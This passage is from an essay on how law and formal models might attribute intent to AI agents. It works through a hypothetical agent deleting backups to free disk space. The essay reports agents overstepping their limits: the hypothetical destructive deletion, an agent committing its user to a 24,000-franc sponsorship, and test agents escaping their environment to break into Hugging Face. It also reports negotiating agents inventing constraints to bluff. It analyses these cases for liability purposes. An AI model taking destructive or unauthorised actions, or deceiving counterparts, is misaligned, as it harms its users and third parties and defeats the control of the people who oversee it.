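Gervais and Nay would keep the concept of intent and ask what each area of law uses it for. They separate three issues that arguments about AI often run together: status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility) and governance (how regulation, liability rules and insurance manage the risk). A court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a tort claim and refuse to do so in a criminal trial, without ever giving the agent legal status. They propose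 five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system chose its own means without human control.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same objective.
- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its design predictably leads people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- **Deployment context:** whether it operates in a high-risk field such as finance or healthcare, or among vulnerable people such as children.

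The five factors don't distinguish between the three disk-space cases. In each one the agent chose the folder itself, pursued the same goal and worked in the same setting, and the engineer relied on it to the same extent. The factors help a court decide whether to treat the agent's conduct as intentional at all, but not which of its effects the agent intended. Opacity is an especially odd guide to that, because the less anyone can explain a deletion, the stronger the case for calling it intentional. Treating opacity this way may be good policy, since it stops companies from benefiting when they deploy systems they can't explain, but opacity isn't evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

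To support the persistence factor, Gervais and Nay ran an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a working web server with user authentication. Across 50 trials, they injected four kinds of failure in random order and at varying severity: missing software packages, file permission errors, port conflicts and configuration files that became corrupted partway through. The agent tried other routes and almost never just repeated a failed command. When all four kinds of failure were active at once, it sometimes switched programming language or wrote cryptographic code by hand. Trials at this highest severity succeeded more often than those at low severity. In some trials the agent gave up on running the server, but it never switched to a different task, so the rate of "goal drift" was zero.

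Gervais and Nay compare this to the way courts treat a person who keeps adapting to obstacles as acting on purpose. The comparison is fair for the server, which the agent had been told to build. It doesn't extend to side effects, because the reported design included nothing valuable that the agent could damage along the way. An agent in case A, B or C would be equally persistent about freeing disk space. Evidence that it intended to destroy the backups would have to come from persistence in deleting them, such as a second attempt after the build had already passed.

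The result has other limits. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The coding agent Claude Code also built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation, with little human steering.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about deployers. A company that knows agents look for another route when blocked can't safely assume that a permission error will stop them. In a second experiment, Gervais and Nay had pairs of agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, though nobody had told them to bluff. Gervais and Nay argue that a deployer who knows about such behaviour, and still releases an agent into a sensitive field without safeguards, looks increasingly reckless. Their argument treats the agent's conduct as evidence of what a human could foresee, and doesn't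 require the agent to have a guilty mind.

### The agent as evidence of its developer's choices

Mukherjee and Chang develop that use of the evidence into a general method. They call it a "permeable" legal fiction, because courts would look through the AI system to the people who shaped it. Corporate personhood, by contrast, often stops courts from reaching the people behind the company. Each of the method's three parts uses a feature of the system as a proxy for an element of human fault.

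Courts would treat the goals a developer built into a system as a proxy for intent. Evidence of those goals could include the reward function (the scoring rule that shapes a model during training) or the data used to fine-tune the model. Building a system to get round copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer intended infringement. A broad goal, such as maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences, might instead point to recklessness or negligence.

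This is a different kind of goal from the one in an agent's log. In case A the agent planned to delete the backups, but that doesn't mean the developer wanted agents to delete backups. The developer may only have rewarded successful builds during training and never checked what the agent had destroyed to achieve them. That would look like carelessness, or recklessness if the developer knew the danger. A court that inferred the developer's purpose directly from the agent's would overstate the developer's fault.

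Mukherjee and Chang treat a system's predictions as a proxy for its developer's foresight. They argue that if a risk appears in the system's own logs, the developer can't claim it was unforeseeable, just as a drug company can't claim ignorance of a side effect that appeared in its clinical data. In case B, the agent's reasoning text might mention that the backups depend on the index. Under their approach, this could help show that the developer had constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law treats a party as having because it should have had it.

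The comparison with clinical data holds better for repeated incidents than for a first one. A drug company has its trial results, and time to read them, before it sells the drug. The agent may have written its warning on a customer's machine, where the developer could not see it, a second before it ran the command. The argument would be much stronger if the developer already held hundreds of earlier logs with similar warnings. Using these warnings as evidence against the developer also creates a poor incentive, since a company whose agents write down fewer risks would leave less evidence against itself.

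An agent's safety design serves as the proxy for its developer's care. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from a 1947 judgment by the American judge Learned Hand, under which failing to take a precaution is a breach of care if *B* < *P* × *L*. Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose one folder deletion in 10,000 destroys data worth $500,000. The expected loss is $50 per deletion, so the developer should keep deleted folders recoverable for a week if that costs less than $50 per deletion.

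They would let the system's own predictions inform *P*, so the difference between cases B and C matters here. Once the agent in case B has written that the backups will be unusable, *P* for that deletion is close to 1, and even a burdensome interruption would be worthwhile. The log would be evidence that a program could have prevented the loss by reading the agent's text and pausing the command. In case C there was no such warning, so the client would have to argue for a general precaution, such as recoverable deletion.

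### Where the plan broke down

Yao puts less weight on what either the human or the model had in mind, and more on where the agent's work departed from the task it had been given. The method starts with the four checks on the log mentioned earlier, which apply to the particular step that did the harm. For the disk-space run, they come out like this:

1. *Did a human set an overall objective?* Yes, the engineer asked for enough space for the build to pass.
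2. *Can the harmful step be traced back to that objective, as a means to it, through the agent's stated subgoals or its commands?* Yes, the agent deleted the folder to free the space.
3. *Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?* This depends on whether the deployer had given it the right to delete that folder.
4. *Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?* Yes, if nobody approved it, because the deletion was irreversible. The boundary also covers steps that affect third parties, have legal consequences or reach outside the user's ordinary environment.

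The answers determine which legal doctrine applies. If the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, Yao uses the control test, which courts use to tell employees from independent contractors. An employer controls how the work is done and is liable for the employee's wrongs on the job. Someone who hires a contractor specifies only the result and is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. The engineer specified a result and left the method to the agent, so would not automatically be liable. Responsibility would move towards the developer or deployer that let the agent delete folders without constraints.

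If the agent pursued a new objective that nobody gave it, Yao applies the doctrine of frolic and detour. An employer remains liable when an employee deviates slightly from the job (a detour), but not when the employee abandons it for his own purposes (a frolic). Suppose the build had passed and the agent had then wiped a second disk for no reason connected with the request. Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, so the client would not have to prove carelessness.

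When a human employee causes harm on a frolic, the client can still sue the employee. An AI agent can't pay damages, so the client would have to rely on product liability, which may not apply. Mukherjee and Chang note that American courts have often refused to classify software as a product, though in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge let a product claim against a chatbot company go ahead.

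The result of the second check can depend on how a court describes the harmful step, because a side effect is by definition not a means to the objective. In case B, deleting the folder was a means to fulfilling the engineer's request, but losing the index was not. If a court described the step as "losing the index", it might classify an ordinary side effect as a frolic and shift the liability. Yao's method works more consistently if the court describes the step as the command that the agent ran and considers the consequences later.

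### The Davos sponsorship

Yao applies the method to an incident the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

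The sponsorship was a means to the access Heyneman had asked for, so Yao treats it as an unauthorised method rather than a frolic. Liability then depends on whether the software gave him a real chance to check a large payment before the agent committed him to it. If the software had no spending cap or confirmation step, the developer, the deployer or the provider of the payment tool may be liable. If Heyneman knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to spend his money, he may share the fault.

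Gervais and Nay's approach could lead to a different result, because they hold that delegating more discretion usually increases the principal's risk. They also rely on apparent authority, a rule that binds a principal if his own conduct led someone else to reasonably believe that an agent could act for him. The organisers couldn't see Heyneman's instructions. If he had presented the agent to them as able to make deals, he might owe the full sponsorship fee, even though he never wanted the sponsorship.

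Part of the disagreement comes from treating two possible claims as one. The control test determines who is liable for an agent's wrongful methods, so it suits a claim by Heyneman against the company that supplied the agent. A claim by the organisers against Heyneman would depend on whether there was a contract, and therefore on whether the agent had authority to make one. A court would not need to decide in either claim whether the agent "meant" to spend $31,000, though the deal it made is clear enough evidence that it did.

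### What California has done

According to Yao, AB 316, a California law approved in October 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. Under that law, the company in the disk-space case could not defeat the client's claim just by showing that the agent chose the folder by itself.

The law does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user, the developer and the design of the system. It bars autonomy only as a standalone defence, so the company could presumably still argue that it had no reason to expect the deletion, or that the developer was more to blame. The same log entry could therefore be evidence of what was foreseeable even if it does not excuse the company.

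The most prominent test so far is California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing that July. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. Bonta bases the case on what the company knew. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

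The California Attorney General cites the agents' behaviour as something OpenAI knew about. He alleges that the company knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The two verbs imply different degrees of fault, since ignoring a sign suggests recklessness and missing one suggests negligence. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

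Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. A spokesman for OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a risky argument on foreseeability, because it is hard to claim that a problem every major lab has identified was unforeseeable.

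Other plaintiffs have also sued the people and companies behind the systems. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California statute over agents that acted without human control. In a case about ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

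Federal policy has so far addressed the standard of care more than intent. An October 2023 executive order called for guidelines on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but the White House rescinded the order in January 2025. Mukherjee and Chang argue that red-teaming remains the industry's standard of care anyway, citing the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework and leading developers' 2023 commitments. If courts agree, a developer that skipped such tests could face a negligence claim without any new federal law.

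### When the agent's intent could change the outcome

In a criminal case, the agent's state of mind can help to show who planned the harm. The law treats a person who uses someone without a guilty mind, such as a child, to commit a crime as the perpetrator, and Gervais and Nay accept that a simple AI system could be used in the same way. If the resentful employee tells the agent that a folder of backups contains only temporary files, a log that puts the agent in case C supports the prosecution, because it shows that the agent acted on the employee's lie. If the log instead shows that the agent chose the backups itself after an honest request to free up space, it helps to clear the person who made the request.

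Such evidence could also protect people who had little control over the system. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang use the case to show how blame can fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had.

Damages can depend on state of mind as well. American courts may award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for intentional wrongs. In copyright cases, "willful" infringement can raise the statutory award to as much as $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model can't infringe willfully because it has no intentions. Even if an agent's log appeared to state an intent to cause harm, the claimant would still have to connect the log to a choice by the developer or deployer, or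 persuade the court to attribute the agent's intent to them. Intent matters less for ordinary compensation, since negligence may be enough.

Earlier logs can matter more than the log of the incident. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a deployer who reads about one deletion and changes nothing is in a worse legal position when the next one happens. What the deployer should have done depends on what the first log showed. If the agent was in case C, better folder labels might have been a reasonable response. If it was in case B, the agent already had the information and went ahead, so better labels would not have helped, and the deployer could tell that from the log. Leaving the logs unread is not safe either. Gervais and Nay suggest that wilful blindness, the rule against deliberately not checking, could apply to companies that decline to test their agents in high-risk settings.

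Finally, the agent's state of mind can affect how a court divides the loss. If the agent was in case C because the client had mislabelled the folder, the client should bear some of the loss. If the harness had dropped a warning from the agent's input, more of the fault lies with whoever built the harness. In case B, where the agent had the warning and deleted the folder anyway, the developer has more to explain. A user who switched off confirmations may bear a larger share, though Yao would require that choice to be informed and specific, and would not let a general permission cover every high-risk act. Where the log is missing or selectively kept, Yao would let courts draw an inference against the party that controlled the logging, so a deployer could lose the benefit of a mistake that really was innocent.

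## Can intent be defined precisely enough to test a machine for it?

Computer scientists have written definitions of intent that let us calculate whether a harm was a means to an agent's goal. The inputs are what the agent valued, what it believed and what else it could have done. The calculation takes a few lines for the disk-space run, but getting those inputs from a real agent is much harder.

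### Drawing a decision as a diagram

Several of the definitions use a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision and the things that depend on it. A square stands for the agent's choice, circles for things that may happen, and a diamond for the value of the result to the agent. An arrow means one thing affects another, and an arrow into the square means the agent knows that fact when it chooses. Each circle has a rule that determines its value from its causes, including chance.

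*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. In a causal diagram of the example, arrows run from Bob's choice to the insurance payment, and from the payment to a diamond representing his utility. Another arrow runs from his choice to the car, but none runs from the car to the diamond, because he gains nothing from its destruction.

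The agent's own picture of the disk-space run would look like this:

- **Case A:** delete folder → backups gone → space free → build passes → value.
- **Case B:** delete folder → temporary files gone → space free → build passes → value. A separate branch runs: delete folder → index gone → backups unreadable.
- **Case C:** the same as case B, without the branch.

In case C, the branch exists, but the agent's model of the world doesn't include it. The definition below uses the agent's model of the world, as the earlier test for a means did.

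### The definition

Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have served the agent just as well had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. Suppose Bob lights a fire to collect insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were sure to be paid anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

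In symbols, the condition is:

*EU*(*π*) ≤ *EU*(*π′*, with *Y* fixed in *W*)

- *π* is the policy the agent followed, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. For a single decision it is just the action.
- *π′* is an alternative policy from a reference set, which lists what the agent could have done instead.
- *EU* is expected utility: the value of each possible result to the agent, weighted by the probability of that result.
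- *Y* is a set of variables that includes the outcome in question. On the right-hand side, each one keeps the value it would have had under *π*, even though the agent now follows *π′*.
- *W* lists the settings, meaning the ways chance might fall, in which each variable in *Y* keeps that value.

If the inequality holds, the agent loses nothing by switching to *π′* as long as *Y* still happens, so it chose *π* over *π′* to bring about *Y*.

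*Y* has to be a set because people often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice giving to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, where no single benefit would be enough to make her give. The inequality holds only when *Y* contains all three, but it would still hold if *Y* also contained the charity's newsletter, which she receives whether she wants it or not. They therefore add a minimality condition, which requires the inequality to fail for any smaller *Y* or *W*. This excludes the newsletter because the other three are enough without it.

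The same condition excludes lucky accidents. If a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield and the signals steer them there, the spy intended that result. The spy did not intend it if the signals were lost and a submarine wandered in by chance.

### The disk-space run in numbers

Suppose that the agent assigns a value of 10 to a passing build, 0 to a failing one, and no value to anything else, and that its only alternative to deleting the folder is to do nothing. Deleting the folder is then worth 10 in all three cases. To test whether the agent intended the loss of the backups, we assume that they are lost even if it does nothing.

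In case A, the missing backups leave free space on the disk, so the build passes and the value is still 10. The inequality holds because 10 ≤ 10. With nothing held fixed, doing nothing would leave the disk full and be worth 0, so the loss is needed and the minimality condition is met. The agent therefore intended the loss as a means.

In case B, the backups are unreadable but the temporary files still fill the disk. The build fails, the value is 0, and 10 ≤ 0 is false. Fixing both the free space and the loss would make the inequality true, but fixing the free space alone would be enough, so minimality excludes the loss and the agent did not intend it.

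In case C, the agent's model contains no such loss. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can't intend an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of deleting the folder | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of doing nothing, with the loss fixed | 10 | 0 | No loss in the agent's model |
| Agent's own probability of the loss | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
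| Result | Intended as a means | Foreseen side effect | Accident |

These results don't depend on the agent being indifferent to the backups. Suppose it values losing them at −3. In case A, deleting and doing nothing with the loss held fixed are now both worth 7, so the agent still intended the loss, even though it would rather have avoided it. In case B, deleting is worth 7 but doing nothing with the loss held fixed is worth −3, so the loss is still a side effect.

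An investigator can also sometimes rule out intent without any numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. In case B, no arrow leads from the unreadable backups to the value, so an investigator who trusts the diagram can conclude that the agent didn't intend to make the backups unreadable. If there is such a chain, intent is possible but not proven.

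### Near-certain side effects

This definition covers only direct intent, but English jurors may also find that a person intended a side effect he knew to be virtually certain. Ashton therefore starts from case law in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), arguing that definitions built on psychology or ethics are less likely to protect programmers from legal action.

Ashton's definition of oblique intent requires the agent to intend one result and consider it almost certain that its action will also cause another. A companion paper, Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), replaces "almost certain" with a probability threshold *C* between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends a side effect if it gives that effect a probability above *C*, either overall or assuming its aim succeeds.

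The agent in case B put the probability of the loss at 0.99, so it obliquely intended the loss if *C* is 0.95 but not if *C* is 0.995. Choosing *C* remains a legal judgment, because the English direction to jurors puts no number on "virtual certainty". The threshold has the advantage of not referring to the agent's values, so a claimant would have to prove what the agent expected but not how much it wanted the build to pass.

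The clause about success covers actions that are unlikely to succeed. Ashton's example is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die if it explodes. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if his plan works. An agent might likewise expect a deletion to have only a 5% chance of succeeding, because it may lack permission, but be 99% sure that the backups will be lost if it does succeed. The overall probability of loss is about 5%, but the agent still obliquely intends the loss. Ashton takes this clause from the Law Commission's draft wording. The *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge has no such clause, so the same act might be only reckless under that definition.

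However, the threshold formula includes only the probability of the loss if the agent acts, not the probability if it doesn't. Suppose the disk was already failing and the backups had a 99% chance of being lost by morning. Under the formula, an agent that deleted unrelated files would obliquely intend the loss of the backups, even though it did nothing to cause it. Ashton's verbal definition avoids this problem by requiring the action to cause the result.

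### From knowledge to recklessness

Lowering the probability in case B changes the legal grade. At 0.99 the agent knew the loss was coming, and at 0.7 it was only reckless. At 0.01 the grade depends on what was at stake. Ashton observes that a 0.5% risk is far more serious when it threatens a life rather than a window, so no single number can define an unreasonable risk.

Small risks matter more for software than for most people because software repeats actions more often. If each deletion has a 0.5% chance of destroying something vital, an agent that makes 1,000 independent deletions has a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once. A deployer should therefore set the acceptable risk for the whole workload rather than for each command.

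The probability also limits how much the agent can have cared about the backups. Suppose the agent assigns a value of −*k* to losing them and believes the probability of loss is *p*. Deleting the folder then has an expected value of 10 − *pk*, which is better than doing nothing only if *k* is less than 10/*p*. At *p* = 0.99, *k* must be below about 10.1, so the backups mattered to the agent barely more than one passing build. At *p* = 0.01, *k* could be almost 1,000, so the deletion is compatible with real concern for the data. This reasoning assumes that the agent weighs values and probabilities consistently, which may not be true of a language model.

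Ashton's definition of direct intent is less useful for separating these cases. It requires that the agent had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that its action could cause it. The agent must also have either aimed at the result or had other actions available that it thought less likely to cause it. Ashton includes this last option because courts infer aims from conduct. For example, a person who fires a loaded gun at someone's head can hardly deny meaning to hurt them.

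If it is read literally, though, that option makes every foreseen side effect directly intended. The agent in case B could have done nothing, which was less likely to ruin the backups. The plane bomber could also have stayed at home, but Ashton treats the passengers' deaths as only obliquely intended. It seems better to use Ward and colleagues' inequality for direct intent and Ashton's threshold for side effects.

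### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

Ward and colleagues built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which defines intent in two steps. An agent intends to *affect* a variable if fixing that variable would remove its reason to act, much as in the inequality above. It intends to *bring about* a particular value if it also thinks that value possible and prefers no other possible value. The second step is meant for cases such as a risky operation in which the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but he intended to bring about survival.

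Ward and colleagues object to the 2018 definition's requirement that the outcome be the best one possible. They imagine a video app whose algorithm gains value when the user watches, so it recommends addictive videos. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm but one it can't influence. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep. It doesn't intend the watching that the addictive videos cause, although that is why it chose them. Ward and colleagues correct both errors by holding the outcome fixed only in settings where the algorithm's choice makes a difference.

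Both definitions leave the choice of alternatives to whoever applies them, and this can change the result. Suppose the agent in case A could also have emptied a download cache and freed just as much space. If the reference set includes that option, the agent could have got 10 without anyone fixing anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's minimality condition then fails for every outcome, so by their definition the agent intended nothing by deleting the backups. This result is backwards, because passing over a harmless option ought to count against the agent.

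Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should often contain only the default action, which is usually to do nothing. They also give an example in which a "moral" alternative is worth adding. A man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one person and keep them clean, or do nothing. He saves one. Compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save that person, but compared with saving two, he also intended to keep his shoes clean.

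The same comparison could be useful in case A. If emptying the cache had taken slightly more work and been worth 9.9, comparing it with the deletion would show that the agent chose the deletion to save 0.1 of effort. An investigator should run both comparisons, because the comparison with doing nothing shows why the agent acted at all, and the comparison with the harmless option shows what it gained by choosing the harmful one.

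The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended, so the closeness problem arises in mathematical models too. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit and kill one man, whose body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a single variable for both, that person intends the death.

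Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that a single variable can represent both hitting the man and killing him if the person can't imagine doing one without the other. Investigators could apply this to case A by asking whether the agent distinguished between removing the files and losing the data. An agent that had just looked for a second copy elsewhere did make that distinction, while an agent that knew it was deleting the only copy had little reason to.

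For case C, where there is no intent to find, they offer a separate measure called degree of blameworthiness. It starts with δ, the amount by which the action made the harm more likely than an alternative would have. It then reduces δ to allow for the extra cost *c* of the alternative:

blameworthiness = δ × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

*N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger *N* is, the less cost reduces the agent's blameworthiness. The probabilities don't have to be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read a drug's safety warnings by the probability of harm he would have expected had he read them. Suppose that looking inside the folder would have shown a 0.99 probability of loss, and that checking first would have avoided the loss at a cost of 0.5. With *N* = 10, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.99 × 9.5/10, or about 0.94. This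 resembles negligence, and an investigator can calculate it without knowing what the agent believed, although they admit that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective.

### Testing behaviour instead of beliefs

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that doesn't require access to the agent's goals. It treats the agent as a function Γ that takes a situation *M* and returns a policy. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if:

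Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* fixed in *W*)

As before, *Y* includes the outcome, and no smaller *Y* or *W* can be enough to produce the change. In practice, this means making the outcome certain and checking whether the agent still acts as it did. If the backups were already gone, the agent in case A would find enough space and leave the folder alone. The agent in case B would still delete the folder if the index were already gone, because the disk would still be full.

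The two versions are equivalent if the agent chooses the best policy in every altered situation and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative. Case A shows why the second requirement matters. Once the loss is held fixed, deleting the folder and doing nothing are both worth 10, so an agent that still deleted the folder, perhaps out of habit, would appear not to have intended the loss. The behavioural version can also attribute intent to almost any system that adapts to its surroundings, so Ward and colleagues consider it more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent.

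They first applied it to results from CoinRun, a video game in which a player runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed course when the coin moved. On an ordinary level, both agents run to the right and finish with the coin, so a record of that run alone would not show which agent intended to get it.

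Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in a few short conversations. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, its first answer was intended to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead. These tests demonstrate the method but don't show how often the model would behave the same way.

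One of the tests gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive, in which case the result is wrong. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the added sentence made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful, in which case teaching the user may have been intentional. The first explanation seems more natural, but the conversation fits both because the added sentence fixed an outcome and also gave the model new information.

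The same thing could easily happen with the disk-space run. If an investigator reran case C and told the agent that the backups in the folder were already lost, the agent would learn that the folder had contained backups. It might then stop to ask the engineer what to do, and because its behaviour had changed, the test would count an honest mistake as intended harm. The investigator should change the disk itself and let the agent discover the change, as it would have in the original run.

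*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at 240 points during a grid task. At each point they added one of three sentences: one asserting that the model's second choice of move was correct, one supporting its first choice, or a neutral one that named no move. The less probability the model gave to its eventual action at that point, the more susceptible it was to the sentence favouring its second choice. How far the model had got in its reasoning accounted for part of this effect. A change of behaviour after an added sentence is therefore weak evidence of intent if the agent was already undecided. Anyone who reruns a current agent should also try a neutral sentence of similar length.

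### Measuring how well the behaviour served the harm

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a different approach. They compare what the agent did with the best and worst ways of bringing about the harm. Let *P* be the probability of harm under the agent's policy, and let *P*max and *P*min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give. They define two quantities:

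- **Scope of agency** = *P*max − *P*min. This is how much the agent's choices could affect the harm.
- **Intention-quotient** = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min). This is 1 if the agent did everything it could to cause the harm and 0 if it did everything it could to avoid it.

Their example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. If the scope of agency is at least 0.5, they count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the recorded collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency was only 0.18, because by then the car could do little to change the outcome. They therefore varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility. After 20 variations, the quotient had risen to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, which they took as evidence that the car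 meant to hit the pedestrian.

*Towards Responsible AI* runs the same analysis on three driving policies. One scored 0.86 and another 0.14, clear results in opposite directions. The third settled at about 0.53, and even 100 scenarios did not produce a verdict. The paper presents the analysis as a way to examine harm after the event, and the method's ability to return "not enough evidence" suits that purpose well.

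However, the intention-quotient doesn't distinguish a means from a side effect. In the disk-space run, the lowest probability of losing the backups is 0, the highest is 1, and deleting the folder makes the loss almost certain. The quotient is therefore close to 1 in all three cases, including the accident. A car that doesn't take pedestrians into account could also score highly without planning to hit one.

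Varying the scenario would help separate case A from case B. If the index were in another folder, the agent in case B would delete the temporary files and leave the backups usable, so its quotient would fall to 0. If the backups were in another folder, the agent in case A would try to delete them there. But the agent in case C would behave just like the one in case B, because they differ only in what they believed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method doesn't use the agent's beliefs, and they claim only incomplete evidence of intent.

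### Automating double effect

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) translates the doctrine's four conditions into formal logic so that a computer can check them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord express the need for a serious enough reason as a rule that the benefits must exceed the harms by a set margin. They add a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have faced the choice, but leave it out of the program because it is too hard to formalise.

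To check whether the bad effect is a means to the good one, the program removes every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect, then tests whether the good effect still follows. The program was tested on two trolley problems. In one, a switch diverts the trolley away from two people and towards a third. In the other, someone pushes the third person in front of the trolley to stop it. The program allowed the switch and rejected the push, which failed only the condition about means.

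If the program removed the backups from the description of case A, deleting the folder would free no space, so losing them was a means. If it removed the index from case B, the build would still pass, so losing the index was a side effect. The agent in case B would still fail the overall test, as it does under the doctrine itself, because the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. No other definition in this section includes this comparison.

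Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the check for a means works less well when the good and bad effects involve the same objects. If an engineer described the harm in case B as "the index in `/data/old` is gone", the program would remove every statement about the index or the folder, including the statement that the folder contains temporary files. It could then no longer show that the build passes, so it would wrongly treat the loss of the index as a means.

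Their check tests whether the action would still have achieved the agent's goal without the harm. Ward and colleagues instead test whether the agent could have achieved its goal without acting if the harm had been certain anyway. The two approaches can disagree. Suppose the folder contains both backups and temporary files, and deleting either would free enough space for the build to pass. If the backups had survived, the build would still have passed, so their loss looks like a side effect. But if their loss had been certain anyway, the agent could have done nothing and still got a passing build, so under Ward and colleagues' definition it intended the loss. Real folders often hold such mixtures, so an investigator should report both results.

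### What the definitions need and a log lacks

All of these methods need a model of what causes what, but a log records only one sequence of events. A snapshot of the disk and a description of the build system would help an investigator work out what else could have happened. This could take considerable work, since Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model of one car and one pedestrian had about 120,000 states. The agent's choices also change what happens next, so the investigator can't replace one command and keep the rest of the log. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) makes this point about asking what an agent would have done under a different instruction. Answering that question requires a model of both the agent's decisions and the environment's responses.

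Logs also omit most of the alternatives. The permissions and the list of tools show what the harness would have let the agent do, but not which options the agent considered. If the agent never considered emptying the cache, comparing the deletion with that option gives better evidence of its competence than of its aims.

An agent's beliefs are the hardest input to obtain. A language model's log doesn't record the probability of each result, such as a 0.99 chance of losing the backups. Ashton presumed in 2021 that an algorithm's judgments of what was foreseeable would be "perfectly observable" to anyone with access to it, which is reasonable for a planner that stores those probabilities.

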